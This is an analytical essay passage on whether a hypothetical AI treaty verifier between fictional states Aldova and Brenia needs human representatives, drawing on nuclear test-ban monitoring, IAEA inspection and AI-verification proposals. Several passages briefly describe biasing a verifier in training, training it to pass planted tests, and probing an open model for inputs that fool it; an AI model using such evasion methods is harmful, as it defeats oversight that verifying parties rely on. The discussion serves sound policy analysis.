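A person who has little control over a system may still get the blame when it fails. Elish (2019) examined this in *Moral Crumple Zones*, a study of well-known accidents with automated systems and the press coverage that followed. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a machine's failure, but that this protects the technology's reputation instead of the person.

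One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979, where a valve stuck open and an indicator light misled the operators into thinking it had closed. Another is the Air France airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to startled pilots. A column in The Observer added the safety driver of an Uber self-driving car. In each case the people at the controls made mistakes, so the dispute is about how much blame they deserved. Elish chose famous accidents, which show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

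Nurses can end up in this position without an accident. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes nurses who still carry the risk when alerts misfire or come without an explanation. When the calls began at Duke, some doctors asked the nurses whether this was a "lawsuit type of thing". They worried that if they rejected a warning and the patient then developed sepsis, the record of the call could support a malpractice claim.

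This fear can lead people to accept a system's findings for a bad reason. A doctor who expects to be sued for ignoring a warning may treat patients who do not need treatment. Aldova's prime minister would find it much easier to explain why she had followed a wrong finding than why she had overruled a right one. If her ministers felt the same, Aldova would accept almost every finding, and nobody would be using the human judgement that was supposed to catch the verifier's mistakes.

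Unlike an operator, who can at least intervene, the commission's spokeswoman would have no influence over the finding. But she would have said on television that the vaccine plant was clean. If people then died of anthrax, the commission would be tempted to dismiss her and keep the software. Elish's argument implies that this might work, since blaming the spokeswoman would leave the verifier's reputation intact. Kroeger's implies the opposite, because an inadequate representative discredits the organisation that appointed her. Which of them is right probably depends on whether the public sees her as careless or learns that nobody in her job could have known the finding was wrong, which a Brenian government would publicise if it wanted to damage the commission.

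Anyone considering the post should therefore ask what she would be answerable for, and get the answer in writing before the first finding. Duke offers a partial example. The nurses could not diagnose, and a one-page fact sheet warned users that the model gave no reasons for its scores. The developers kept responsibility for the software under the motto "we built it, we own it", an outside board monitored safety, and the team discussed in advance when to switch the system off. Everyone therefore knew where to take a complaint about the model, but doctors still complained to the nurse on the telephone.

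The commission could also give its spokeswoman more control, such as the right to delay a finding she thought unsound. She would then deserve more of the blame for a mistake. But each government would suspect her of delaying findings to help the other, and both would try to influence her, which would undermine the appeal of a verifier that neither side could instruct.

### When a representative helps

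Duke's nurses helped most where staff would otherwise have ignored the system. They filtered its warnings and added what they knew about the patient. The people they spoke to were free to disagree and could soon find out who was right. A commission could reproduce all but the last of these conditions by giving its spokeswoman access to the evidence and presenting its findings as questions for Brenia to answer. Aldova, however, would not soon learn whether the plant was complying with the treaty.

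A human representative would probably make little difference to people who had good evidence of their own about the verifier's accuracy. The emergency doctors knew which patients the model had missed, and the nurses' tact did not change their opinion of it. Aldova's intelligence analysts would be in a similar position if they had run their own tests, while legislators with no test results would have more reason to be swayed by the representative.

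A representative is most likely to lower acceptance if she prompts a comparison that makes the AI look worse, or if the audience distrusts her more than the machine. Patients rated a doctor who used AI lower than one who did not, and Brenia might trust an Aldovan less than software that both governments had tested. She could also do harm if the audience expected reasons and she had none to give. The doctors Sarro spoke to could check on the patient themselves, but Brenia's ministers could only ask the spokeswoman.

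## What people and instruments do in treaty verification

Treaty organisations have put people between machines and governments for much longer than hospitals have put nurses between software and doctors. The closest existing equivalent to Aldova and Brenia's AI verifier is a data centre in Vienna, where software searches recordings from around the world for signs of a nuclear explosion. Analysts recruited from many countries correct the software's findings, and each government then decides for itself what happened.

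### How the test-ban data centre works

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 187 signatories, but the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them, including the United States and China, have not. Meanwhile, a preparatory commission, generally known as the CTBTO, builds and tests the monitoring network. By the end of 2025 it had certified 293 of the 321 planned stations. Most record vibrations in the ground, sea or air, and the others collect radioactive particles and gases.

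Software does the first six hours of work alone. CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* describes how it searches each station's recordings and stores the time, size and direction of every signal that stands out. It then has to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event, when there are typically more than 100 detectable earthquakes a day. It completes a first list of events within an hour and requests recordings from further stations to locate them more accurately. A second list follows within four hours, once slower sound waves in the air have arrived, and a third within six.

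Analysts then examine every event on the third list. They delete events that did not happen, correct locations, and fix cases where the software combined two events or counted one event twice. They also search the recordings for events it missed. Ali and Alamneh explain in a 2025 poster on this search that the automatic processing makes false associations and overlooks valid events. In a count from 2023, analysts had added about a fifth of the confirmed events by hand. Deletions matter even more, since the review roughly halves the number of events that qualify for further attention. According to an older CTBTO page, *Data Processing at the International Data Centre*, senior analysts check the work of junior analysts.

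The analysts' bulletin then goes back to a computer, which tries to remove clearly natural events. An earthquake usually sends out weak P-waves, which arrive first, and strong S-waves, while an explosion usually sends out strong P-waves and weak S-waves. A South Korean station recorded this difference between North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 and an earthquake in the same region four years earlier. The program also considers depth, because nobody can set off a bomb hundreds of kilometres underground.

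In their summary of 25 years of results, Villagrán, Mialle and Graham expect the screening program to rule out 32 per cent of events. It does not consider another 35 per cent because they are too small, and it lacks the data to judge 19 per cent. It examines the remaining 14 per cent but cannot rule them out. Presumably almost all of these are earthquakes or mine blasts, since North Korea is the only state known to have tested a nuclear weapon this century. A government that treated every event left on the list as a nuclear test would be wrong thousands of times a year.

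Radioactive traces take longer to detect than seismic waves because they can take two weeks to reach a station, and a laboratory or detector then has to measure them. Software sorts the results and experts review them. If the levels are unusual, a weather model traces the air back towards its source. These traces matter because seismic waves cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical.

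The CTBTO never announces that a state has broken the treaty. It provides data and bulletins, and governments assess them. Its head, Robert Floyd, writes in *Less testing was a choice* that the system "does not ask the world to trust" but gives it a way to check. That is true only of states that employ seismologists, because others have had no means of checking. Since 2022 a CTBTO programme has helped 13 states to open or reactivate their accounts for the data, and 17 to establish or revive a national centre that could analyse them. A state without such a centre has to trust the analysts in Vienna or a better equipped ally.

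### NET-VISA and the analysts

NET-VISA is a machine-learning program that groups signals from many stations into events. It grew out of a workshop the CTBTO held with researchers in 2009. The program it was designed to replace tries combinations of signals at points on a grid covering the Earth, and its many settings are slow to adjust by hand. NET-VISA learns most of its settings from bulletins that analysts have already corrected.

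The program uses past bulletins to estimate how often each station misses a signal, how often it registers a false one, and how far its measured arrival times tend to stray from the predicted ones. It then proposes a set of events and repeatedly alters it, by moving an event or reassigning a signal, to find the set that best explains the recordings. It scores each event by comparing the probability of the recorded signals if the event happened with their probability if they were only noise, and discards events whose signals are better explained as noise.

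In the year to July 2019, NET-VISA's list contained about 86 per cent of the events in the analysts' final bulletin, compared with 70 per cent for the older program's list. But about 53 per cent of the events NET-VISA proposed did not appear in that bulletin, only slightly better than the older program's 56 per cent. Some of those were real events too small to qualify, but a government that received NET-VISA's output directly would still have had to throw out about half of it.

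Analysts also miss events. In one test, NET-VISA found 116 events that the existing bulletin lacked, in three days of data that analysts had already reviewed. Two of their colleagues accepted 42 of these as genuine, although only six were large enough for the final bulletin. From January 2018, all the analysts could call up NET-VISA's extra events after finishing the older program's list. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, report that this added about 4.6 per cent to the events the analysts recorded.

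The member states' technical working group agreed in 2025 to go further and let analysts start from NET-VISA's list. This was 16 years after the workshop, even though analysts would still examine every suggestion the program made. The caution is understandable, because governments had to agree to the change, and a new program that missed a test would embarrass all of them. It also gave the analysts seven years to learn what the program was good at. Aldova and Brenia could introduce their verifier in the same way, by having human analysts judge each case before looking at the software's suggestions.

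NET-VISA learns from the people who check it, which would cause more trouble in an AI verifier. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes a new measure of quality that compares automatic bulletins with human ones. If the analysts consistently overlooked some kind of event, the program could learn to overlook it too and still score well. The CTBTO can partly guard against this with independent catalogues of earthquakes whose locations seismologists know precisely, but a treaty on biological weapons would have no comparable catalogue of secret laboratories.

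The other is that NET-VISA's estimates change. The version that analysts used from 2018 updated them weekly from the latest 60 days of bulletins. Shashkin and colleagues use five to ten years of data and keep the estimates fixed for a year or more, so that the program treats similar events alike. Brenia would certainly want the same consistency from a verifier. If the software cleared an Aldovan plant in March and reported a violation at a similar Brenian one in April, Brenia would first ask what had changed.

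Another worry was that the program would be bad at finding secret nuclear tests. It takes past earthquakes into account when it judges how likely an event is at a given place, and a government could hold a test where earthquakes are rare. The developers therefore gave every place on Earth some probability of an event. They also pointed to North Korea's 2013 test, whose signals were so strong that it had an overall score of 821.5 even though its location lowered the score by 12.7. Location would matter more for a much weaker explosion, which a state that wanted to cheat would presumably choose.

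### A disputed tremor in China

In February 2026 US Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, he said that a station in Kazakhstan had measured an explosion of magnitude 2.75 at the Lop Nor test site, 720 kilometres away. Yeaw, a nuclear engineer by training, thought it was very unlikely to be anything else, and said China had muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground chamber. The Chinese embassy called the allegation "entirely unfounded" and an excuse for the United States to resume testing.

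The station belongs to the CTBTO's network. Floyd confirmed that it had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. He said it was impossible to assess their cause with confidence from these data alone, because the network can identify events consistent with nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these were far smaller. Swissinfo's *CTBTO confirma que hubo dos detonaciones en 2020 en China* reports that he also said the treaty provides ways to deal with disputed claims and smaller explosions, but that states can use them only once it is in force.

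The last of these is an on-site inspection, which would need the votes of at least 30 of the 51 states on the organisation's executive council. The CTBTO practises for such inspections, and Chernenko interviewed Floyd for *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* during a 2026 exercise in Namibia. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part. One team played the inspectors, another the state under suspicion, and others the governments that had asked for the inspection. The organisers had planted evidence for the inspectors to find. A real inspection of Lop Nor in 2020, had one been possible, might have settled the matter, since inspectors can look for radioactive gas seeping out of the ground.

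All three parties accepted that the ground had shaken but disagreed about what the recordings meant. A government without seismologists could only compare the people making the claims. Yeaw served a president whose government was considering new tests, and the embassy's spokesman represented the accused country. Floyd had less at stake in either answer, although he needed both countries' cooperation and had a network's reputation to protect. His most useful contribution was to state the limits of what the instruments could show. An AI verifier that always produced a probability would have produced one for this tremor too, and whichever government the number favored would have quoted it.

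### Cameras and inspectors at the atomic agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). Cameras and seals cover the time between visits, and some of the equipment sends data to the agency continuously.

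Someone has to look at the pictures, almost all of which show a room where nothing is happening. The agency has therefore worked on image-recognition software that picks out the frames an inspector should see, such as those showing workers moving a container of spent fuel. The inspector then decides whether the movement matches what the state declared. But an inspector who saw only the selected frames could not notice a movement the software had missed. The test-ban analysts are better protected against such mistakes because they also search the recordings themselves.

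Under the IAEA's statute, people decide whether a state has complied, and politicians make the final decision. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to a board of 35 governments. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. All 35 governments had received the same report. Neither better cameras nor an AI would have changed the vote of a government that abstained for diplomatic reasons.

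### Devices that both sides can accept

Inspecting nuclear warheads can expose more secrets than filming a power station. Suppose Aldova and Brenia agree to dismantle warheads, and Aldova's inspectors want to confirm that a sealed container in Brenia holds one. A radiation detector could confirm this, but its full readings would also reveal how Brenia designs its weapons. Engineers have therefore developed detectors with an "information barrier". These detectors analyse the readings internally and show the inspector only a green or red light.

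Each side then has a different worry about the device. Aldova has to authenticate it, that is, satisfy itself that the light depends on what is in the container and that Brenia has not rigged it. Brenia has to certify it, that is, satisfy itself that it is safe to use near explosives and cannot store or transmit secrets. Measures that reassure one side tend to alarm the other. Aldova would like to take the device home afterwards and dismantle it, but Brenia cannot allow this because some of the readings might still be inside. Brenia would prefer to build the device itself, but then Aldova would have little reason to trust the light.

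A partial solution is to build many identical copies. Aldova picks one at random for the measurement and another to take apart at home, so Brenia would have to sabotage nearly all of them to be confident of affecting the measurement. But this works only if taking a copy apart would reveal the sabotage. Researchers have shown they can corrupt a chip by changing the chemical treatment of tiny areas of its silicon. This leaves the circuit's layout the same, and ordinary optical inspection doesn't reveal the change.

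From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked together on measuring devices of this kind but never put one into use. American and Russian negotiators have not agreed on a chip design that both sides trust, although each is comfortable with its own. Researchers at Princeton built a detector around a processor from the 1970s, because chipmakers at that time could not have foreseen its use in inspecting warheads and so had no reason to tamper with it.

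A large AI model cannot run on a 1970s processor. The model would also have to be authenticated separately from the hardware, because its makers could have biased it in training. Untampered hardware would still run the biased model, and a fingerprint of the approved software would not reveal the bias.

Certification would also be awkward. Brenia would be handing over its vaccine industry's records and would want to be sure that the verifier's findings revealed nothing confidential. A bare figure of 85 per cent would reveal very little, but Brenia needs the reasons behind it for its defence, and Aldova's legislators need them to judge the case. A page of reasons, naming suppliers and quantities, would reveal much more. The commission would have to negotiate how much the verifier could disclose, and its staff could explain a finding only within those limits.

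### Who inspects whom

For 13 years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that came out, to confirm none carried a missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén and colleagues begin with this example because the most common arrangement is for the parties to inspect each other.

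The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University has a database of arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. It lists 99 compliance mechanisms, and one treaty can have several. The parties inspect each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements (95 per cent). International institutions do the inspecting in 5 per cent of bilateral mechanisms and 47 per cent of multilateral ones. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the multilateral figure. A body set up by the treaty itself inspects in 26 per cent of multilateral mechanisms, and an existing outside body does so in 21 per cent.

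The two teams produced their analyses at a two-day research sprint in April 2026, where about 60 professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students worked with the centre's data. The teams give different totals for the agreements, 31 and 33. The percentages are probably accurate enough as counts, but they cover few cases. Several of the bilateral mechanisms also come from the same few American–Soviet treaties, so the 58 mechanisms reflect far fewer than 58 separate decisions.

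Andersson Sundén and colleagues offer a sensible explanation. Two states can inspect each other, but a hundred states cannot all do so, and a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. The data support the first point better than the second, because they show who was assigned to verify, but not whether anyone believed the results. Chennery and colleagues found that institutions carry out only 21 per cent of mechanisms overall, but nine of the 13 for challenge inspections, in which one state demands a visit to another because it suspects cheating. This may be because states prefer a neutral inspector when one accuses another, or because large treaties were more likely to include challenge inspections.

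Aldova and Brenia have a bilateral treaty with a joint commission, which is unusual by these figures. Two rivals would normally each send their own inspectors, who would report to a government that already trusted them, so it would matter less whether the other side trusted them too.

### Inspections without inspectors

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side to send inspectors to the other's bases, but Russia had suspended its participation and opposed intrusive inspections. *Inspections Without Inspectors*, a Federation of American Scientists report written as the treaty was running out, proposed an interim agreement that would keep the treaty's limits and replace the visits with satellites.

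The host would make its weapons easier to monitor by satellite. Its crews would open missile silos as a satellite passed overhead to show whether they held missiles, and put unique markings on bombers and mobile launchers so that analysts could count them. They would expose a missile's re-entry vehicles, the cones that hold the warheads, to show how many warheads it carried. AI would help detect, classify and count the bombers in the images. The federation calls these arrangements "cooperative technical means", after the "national technical means", mainly satellites, that the superpowers relied on during the Cold War.

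The plan would do without inspectors, but it would still need a lot of people. The two governments would resume the notifications and data exchanges that New START required, so officials would have to compile declarations and answer queries about them. Crews would have to carry out the displays at agreed times. Each side's analysts would interpret the pictures, and its leaders would decide whether a discrepancy was a mistake or a violation. Officers of the two hostile armed forces would lose the inspection visits, where they regularly met and could form an opinion of each other. Giddens would have counted those visits as access points.

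The visit also provided information. The federation concedes that a satellite cannot tell a real warhead from a decoy, so the displays would set only an upper limit on the number deployed. It also accepts some remaining uncertainty about cheating in return for an agreement that is easier to negotiate. This seems a reasonable trade-off for silos and bombers, which are large and stand outdoors, but it would be a poor one for Brenia's vaccine plant, where everything that matters happens indoors.

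Another advantage of the plan, which the federation's summary does not dwell on, is that neither side would have to authenticate a device the other had handled, because each would use its own satellites, computers and image-recognition software. The host controls only what it displays. AI used this way advises one government, and nobody else has to accept its verdict. This avoids the hardest problems of a shared AI verifier, but the two sides lose the common finding that was the reason for having one.

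### Plans for verifying AI agreements

Researchers who design verification for agreements about AI, under which states might limit the training or use of powerful models, also give people a role. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international organisation modelled partly on the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague and partly on the CTBTO. It would mainly monitor electricity use, exports of advanced chips and patterns of cloud computing continuously. Human inspectors would visit when something looked abnormal, when a state asked, or on a routine schedule at the largest sites.

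However, the researchers would not require a government to make an accusation before every inspection. They think states rarely invoke challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally, so they want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically. This would help a small state that suspected a larger state's client. But a threshold set slightly too low would send inspectors to innocent companies every week. The researchers leave the choice of threshold to future work, and the people who set it would hold much of the power that governments had given up.

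An AI inspectorate might struggle to hire and keep people able to recognise a dangerous model. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspectorate would also have to revise its methods constantly, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work. Chennery and colleagues propose a more modest start, with governments overseeing laboratories under bilateral agreements while an international inspectorate slowly develops.

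Another draft design, for use inside a data centre, gets around the shortage of chips that both sides trust. An optical splitter, which is a piece of glass, sends identical copies of all data leaving the building to two computers, one belonging to each side. The inspecting side's computer may send home only short fingerprints of the data, so it cannot be used to smuggle out secrets. The inspecting side later picks some outputs at random, and the operator has to reproduce them in a sealed room inside the data centre, where both sides' computers rerun the calculation and compare the fingerprints.

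A few hundred random checks can be enough to detect a low rate of breaches. If a fraction *p* of the outputs broke the agreement, the chance that *n* random checks would all miss them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1 per cent of outputs in breach and 300 checks, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Three hundred clean results would therefore give 95 per cent confidence that less than 1 per cent of the traffic was in breach, however large the data centre. The calculation assumes that all the traffic passes through the splitter and that a check detects every breach it examines. Rerunning a calculation proves that the operator has described it truthfully, but it takes judgement to decide whether the answer to a question about viruses helped a doctor or a weapons programme.

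People would therefore have to make sure that no second cable left the building, examine the tamper-proof housings, and write rules about which uses were allowed. If the two sides' computers disagreed, a neutral third party's computer could assess the apparent violation, or a team of people could come and look at the data. The design leaves that choice to the treaty's negotiators. Neither this design nor the proposed inspectorate gives anyone the job of explaining a finding to the legislators and citizens of the accused country.

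## Whether an AI verifier would need human representatives

The researchers who design inspectorates for AI may be right to do without a spokesperson. Whether Aldova and Brenia's commission needs one depends on what she would do. She might explain findings, answer challenges to them, bear responsibility if they are wrong, check the system from inside, or reassure people by her manner. These are separate jobs, and a person need not do all of them.

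### Five jobs and what else could do them

The AI verifier could do much of the explaining itself. It could tell Aldova's legislators which records and images it had weighed and patiently answer hundreds of their questions, while doing the same in Brenian for the other side. But its account might be wrong. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) reports that publicly available AI assistants frequently misclassify products when given a country's export control lists, because they lose track of the layers of conditions and exceptions. A verifier that had misread the rules on fermentation tanks would probably still give a fluent explanation of its mistaken finding. A technical proof could show which model had run on which records, but not why the answer was 85 per cent. A written rule could require an explanation to list the main records behind a finding, but the AI or a person would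 still have to write the explanation.

Answering challenges depends more on rules. The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) proposes a designated body to assess compliance and an appeals process for states that contest its assessments. The AI could help by producing a new figure within minutes of receiving Brenia's veterinary records. But an appeal to the software that made the finding would be of little use, because whatever led it to misread the tanks may lead it to misread the appeal. A second AI from a different maker would be a better judge, but somebody would have to decide between the two if they disagreed. SIPRI points out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no body or agreed procedure through which states could assess, contest or act on an AI's analysis, and warns that introducing an AI could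 therefore amplify disagreement.

Neither the AI nor a proof has anything to lose, so a rule can assign responsibility only to a person or an organisation. The treaty could make the commission liable as a body and set up a fund to compensate a falsely accused vaccine maker, and then no individual would have to represent the system in public. Technical records would help to trace blame. SIPRI describes shared ledgers that store time stamps and digital fingerprints of official documents, so that reviewers can later check whether anyone altered them. These would show that a Brenian customs file had changed in April, but not whether the original was accurate.

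A technical proof is most useful for checking the system from inside. *TRUCE* (2024) describes a way to test an AI model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The model's owner and the tester each encrypt their material so that only a sealed computing environment can open it, which then outputs the result. Aldova could run its planted cases this way without showing them to engineers who might train the verifier to pass them, and the commission would not have to hand over the model. People would still have to invent good cases and decide what score was too low.

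Proofs and rules have no manner that could reassure people, but an AI that talks does, though it is less clear whether its manner is evidence that it can be trusted.

### Relying on the system alone

Luhmann's standard example of system trust was money, which people accept without meeting anyone from the central bank. On this model, an AI verifier would need good controls and a long track record, but would not need human representatives.

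Engineers have deliberately tried to build such systems. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, without a bank, and its admirers call it "trustless". According to *Human-centric Literature on Trust for SfTI Veracity Spearhead* (2023), a literature review, others prefer "confidence machine", because the technology creates shared expectations that its transactions are correct. *ExTRUST* (2023) applies cryptography to arms control. States hoard secret software flaws for use in cyberattacks, and the protocol lets them find out which flaws more than one of them holds, without a trusted third party. It works for up to about ten states, because the data they must exchange grows with the square of their number.

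An AI could extend this to questions that cryptography cannot handle. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a model as the trusted third party between people who distrust each other. In its simplest example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. They agree on a model, the exact instruction it will receive, and the only answers it may give, "first" or "second". The model keeps no memory of its inputs. The paper also describes a thought experiment in which researchers put the hardware inside a cage that blocks radio signals and compare X-ray images of it with the blueprints. Brenia could submit its vaccine records to such a machine and be fairly sure that it would output only an answer in the agreed form.

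The best objection is that these arrangements move trust around without removing it. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) lists what users of a "trustless" ledger still have to trust: the cryptography, the code, the developers, and most of the other users, who could subvert the ledger by colluding. Nor does a ledger ensure that the data entered into it are true. Shumailov and colleagues admit that someone has to vet the model beforehand, and that for now the parties would need a host they all trust to run it. They also call its guarantees heuristic and weaker than those of cryptography, partly because human language is too imprecise to turn every question into a mathematical function. For example, "Is this a weapons programme?" lacks the precision of "Do these two lists overlap?"

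A defender of relying on the system alone can reply that this remaining trust does not require a representative. People who pay by card rely on cryptographers they don't know and feel no need to meet. That seems right, so relying on the people behind a system is not in itself a reason to have a spokesperson. The position is weaker in another respect, because a verifier's verdicts are not confirmed by everyday use, as money is. Relying on the system alone therefore suits routine work in which errors soon come to light, such as matching one country's declared exports against another's declared imports.

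Even there, good technology is not enough to attract users. SIPRI mentions TradeLens, a shared ledger that the shipping company Maersk built with IBM, which failed at least partly for lack of buy-in, incentives and institutional support.

### Having someone to meet

Giddens argues that people form and settle their doubts about a system at access points, where they meet its representatives. The verifier would raise few doubts in a quiet year, but when it reported the vaccine plant, people would have doubts at once and take them to whoever they could reach. An Aldovan legislator might want to ask a human being, "Would you act on this?" Experientia's *What does it mean to trust a technology?* summarises an article in which Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, says more bluntly that people trust people, not things.

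The best objection to sending human representatives comes from studies of the police. If a representative, like a police officer, can lose people's confidence in the system's effectiveness but hardly win any, a cautious commission might prefer to send nobody. A gifted representative could also help a bad verifier gain acceptance. *What is trust in technology?*, from Cambridge University's Trust & Technology Initiative, observes that an audience can reject technology that works flawlessly, and that deeply flawed technology can spread because users misplace their trust.

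However, the commission will have access points whether or not it appoints them. If it appoints nobody, journalists will call an engineer, the head of the company that trained the model, or an Aldovan minister who is glad to speak for it. Brenia would then hear about the accusation from the person it least wanted to hear it from. So the commission can only choose whether its representative has prepared for the job.

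This reply justifies the post as a way to limit damage, but it does not show that meeting a spokeswoman would lead a skeptical government to accept a finding. Nobody has measured that effect on governments.

### An institution that can audit and punish

Most Aldovans will never meet the spokeswoman or test the software. In *The Sanction of Authority*, the computing researchers Knowles and Richards (2021) consider people in this position. They argue that the public distrusts AI mainly because no regulatory system visibly guarantees that it deserves trust, and much less because people have difficulty understanding how it works.

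Knowles and Richards begin by rejecting the account of trust that research on trustworthy AI tends to borrow from management studies. In that account, one colleague judges another's ability, benevolence and integrity, decides whether to accept the risk of relying on him, and then acts. Knowles and Richards think members of the public cannot take any of these steps with AI. People lack the skill to judge it and often don't know that they are dealing with it. They cannot weigh risks they do not understand, and they have nothing to decide, because they are "subject to AI" rather than users of it.

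In their view, "AI-as-an-institution" is what the public can trust or distrust. They mean the whole arrangement that sets rules for organisations such as AI companies and gives somebody the means to enforce them, not the companies themselves or any single agency. People need not assess each AI if they believe this arrangement weeds out bad ones, just as they do not assess each doctor's training.

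Knowles and Richards use structuration theory, which Giddens published before his work on access points, to describe what such an arrangement consists of. The theory holds that social structures shape what people do and exist only because people keep reproducing them through their actions. Giddens distinguished three dimensions of structure.

Signification is the shared meaning of symbols. Patients, for example, recognise a white coat as the sign of a doctor. For AI, it would include agreement on what counts as evidence, such as which statistics show that a system is fair. The commission would need to define what its figures mean. If Aldova's newspapers read 85 per cent as near certainty, while Brenia's lawyers read it as one chance in seven that their client is innocent, the two sides will also argue about what the number means.

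Legitimation consists of norms and values, which an institution makes visible by punishing people who break them. The commission might have a rule against altering shipping records, but outsiders would take the rule much more seriously after reading how the commission punished the last person who broke it.

Domination is power over things or over other people. Knowles and Richards want outside auditors with the technical skill to examine an AI and the legal authority to act on what they find. For the commission, this would mean auditors who could demand the training records, suspend the verifier and have an engineer dismissed. Knowles and Richards add that people trust power more when the system itself checks it than when everything depends on a powerful individual's goodwill.

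Each dimension needs the others. Auditors cannot punish a breach of a rule that nobody has defined, and a rule that nobody enforces loses its legitimacy. Knowles and Richards expect documentation to connect the dimensions. Developers would record how they had trained and tested an AI, in a form designed for auditors rather than the public. The auditors' decisions would gradually form something like case law, with known examples of trustworthy and untrustworthy systems that later documents could cite. Citizens would not read any of this and would need to know only that someone with the necessary skill, resources and authority had read it.

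Representatives still matter on this account, but their work changes. Knowles and Richards count companies, legislators and regulators among those who represent AI to the public, and distinguish good facework from bad. Representatives earn trust by referring to the audits, announcing that they have found and withdrawn a harmful system, and explaining how what the auditors look for relates to what people fear. They lose trust by promising what AI will do one day, hiding failures, or displaying certificates that organisations have awarded themselves.

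They also count explaining to the public how an AI works as bad facework. They argue that such explanations imply that ordinary people must judge the system for themselves, which the institution should spare them. They do want people to be able to challenge an AI, including in court, because lawsuits would help to develop the rules. So the commission's spokeswoman should say on television that the auditors suspended the software for nine days in March because it had misread Brenian customs codes, and what the engineers then changed, rather than draw diagrams of the software.

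Knowles and Richards offer a theory without measurements, so their paper doesn't test whether explanations erode trust. The theory does fit the survey on medical AI, in which Americans were more willing to accept the technology if a regulator had approved it. But the claim about explanations is hard to apply to an accused state. Georgetown Security Studies Review recommends giving a state under suspicion explicit reasoning, and Brenia's scientists would rightly refuse to rely on an auditor's word alone. The two recommendations are compatible if the public gets the audits and the accused state gets the reasons.

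The more serious objection is that the argument assumes a state that can enforce the rules. An auditor can punish a bank because courts and police back her. No such authority stands above Aldova and Brenia, so if Brenia refuses to hand over its records, the commission's auditors can only report the refusal. Regulators can also lose the public's trust by appearing to serve someone else. In *The trustification of AI*, Bareis (2024) reports that industry lobbyists had by far the most meetings with the European Commission about the European Union's AI Act, and warns that if people see regulation favouring powerful interests, their distrust can spread to "the system" as a whole. A treaty commission that depended on one country's AI company would invite the same suspicion.

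The reply is that the auditors need power over the commission, not over the two states. A treaty could let them suspend the software, publish its failures and end a contractor's contract. Punishing Brenia for making anthrax is a separate task, which existing verification bodies don't have either. As for capture, Bareis cites the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's phrase "institutionalized distrust", meaning rules that assume someone will try to take over the institution. For example, Aldova and Brenia might each appoint an auditor who could suspend the verifier. Brenia's auditor could then suspend it just before an unwelcome finding, so the rules would have to require a published reason and limit the suspension to, say, ten days.

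### Specialists from each side

Aldova's defence ministry might consider even this too weak a basis for leaving vaccines in storage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets the standard that other countries should be able to verify compliance, rather than the agreement "merely being trust-backed", and it assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that states may refuse to restrain themselves if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage. Both papers concern AI treaties, but an anthrax treaty presents the same difficulty.

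On this view, each state needs its own specialists inside the system rather than a shared spokesperson. These specialists would have access to the training records and the log of changes, and would report to their own government. Political parties similarly send agents to watch election counts, and the losing candidate accepts the result partly because his own agent saw the ballots. Rivals might go further and build the verifier together. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), joint work on verification could increase mutual trust in the result and make the parties more likely to use it.

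However, Brenia's specialists would learn what the verifier looks for. A weapons programme with a copy of the verifier could adjust its orders for tanks until the software stopped detecting them, whereas an election agent who knows how the count works can't use that knowledge to forge ballots. Shumailov and colleagues raise this problem about open models, whose inner settings anyone can obtain, because adversaries can search at leisure for inputs that fool them. Yet they also say that outsiders can fully confirm which software is running only if the model and the code are open. The openness that would satisfy Aldova that nobody had rigged the verifier would therefore also help Brenia evade it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* adds that verification work can uncover unknown properties of a model, which could strengthen a rival.

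The commission could reduce the problem by letting specialists watch the training and run a limited number of logged tests in a locked room, without taking a copy home. But each restriction would leave something unchecked, and a determined cheat would hide the bias there. I expect negotiators would spend more time on these terms of access than on anything to do with a spokesperson.

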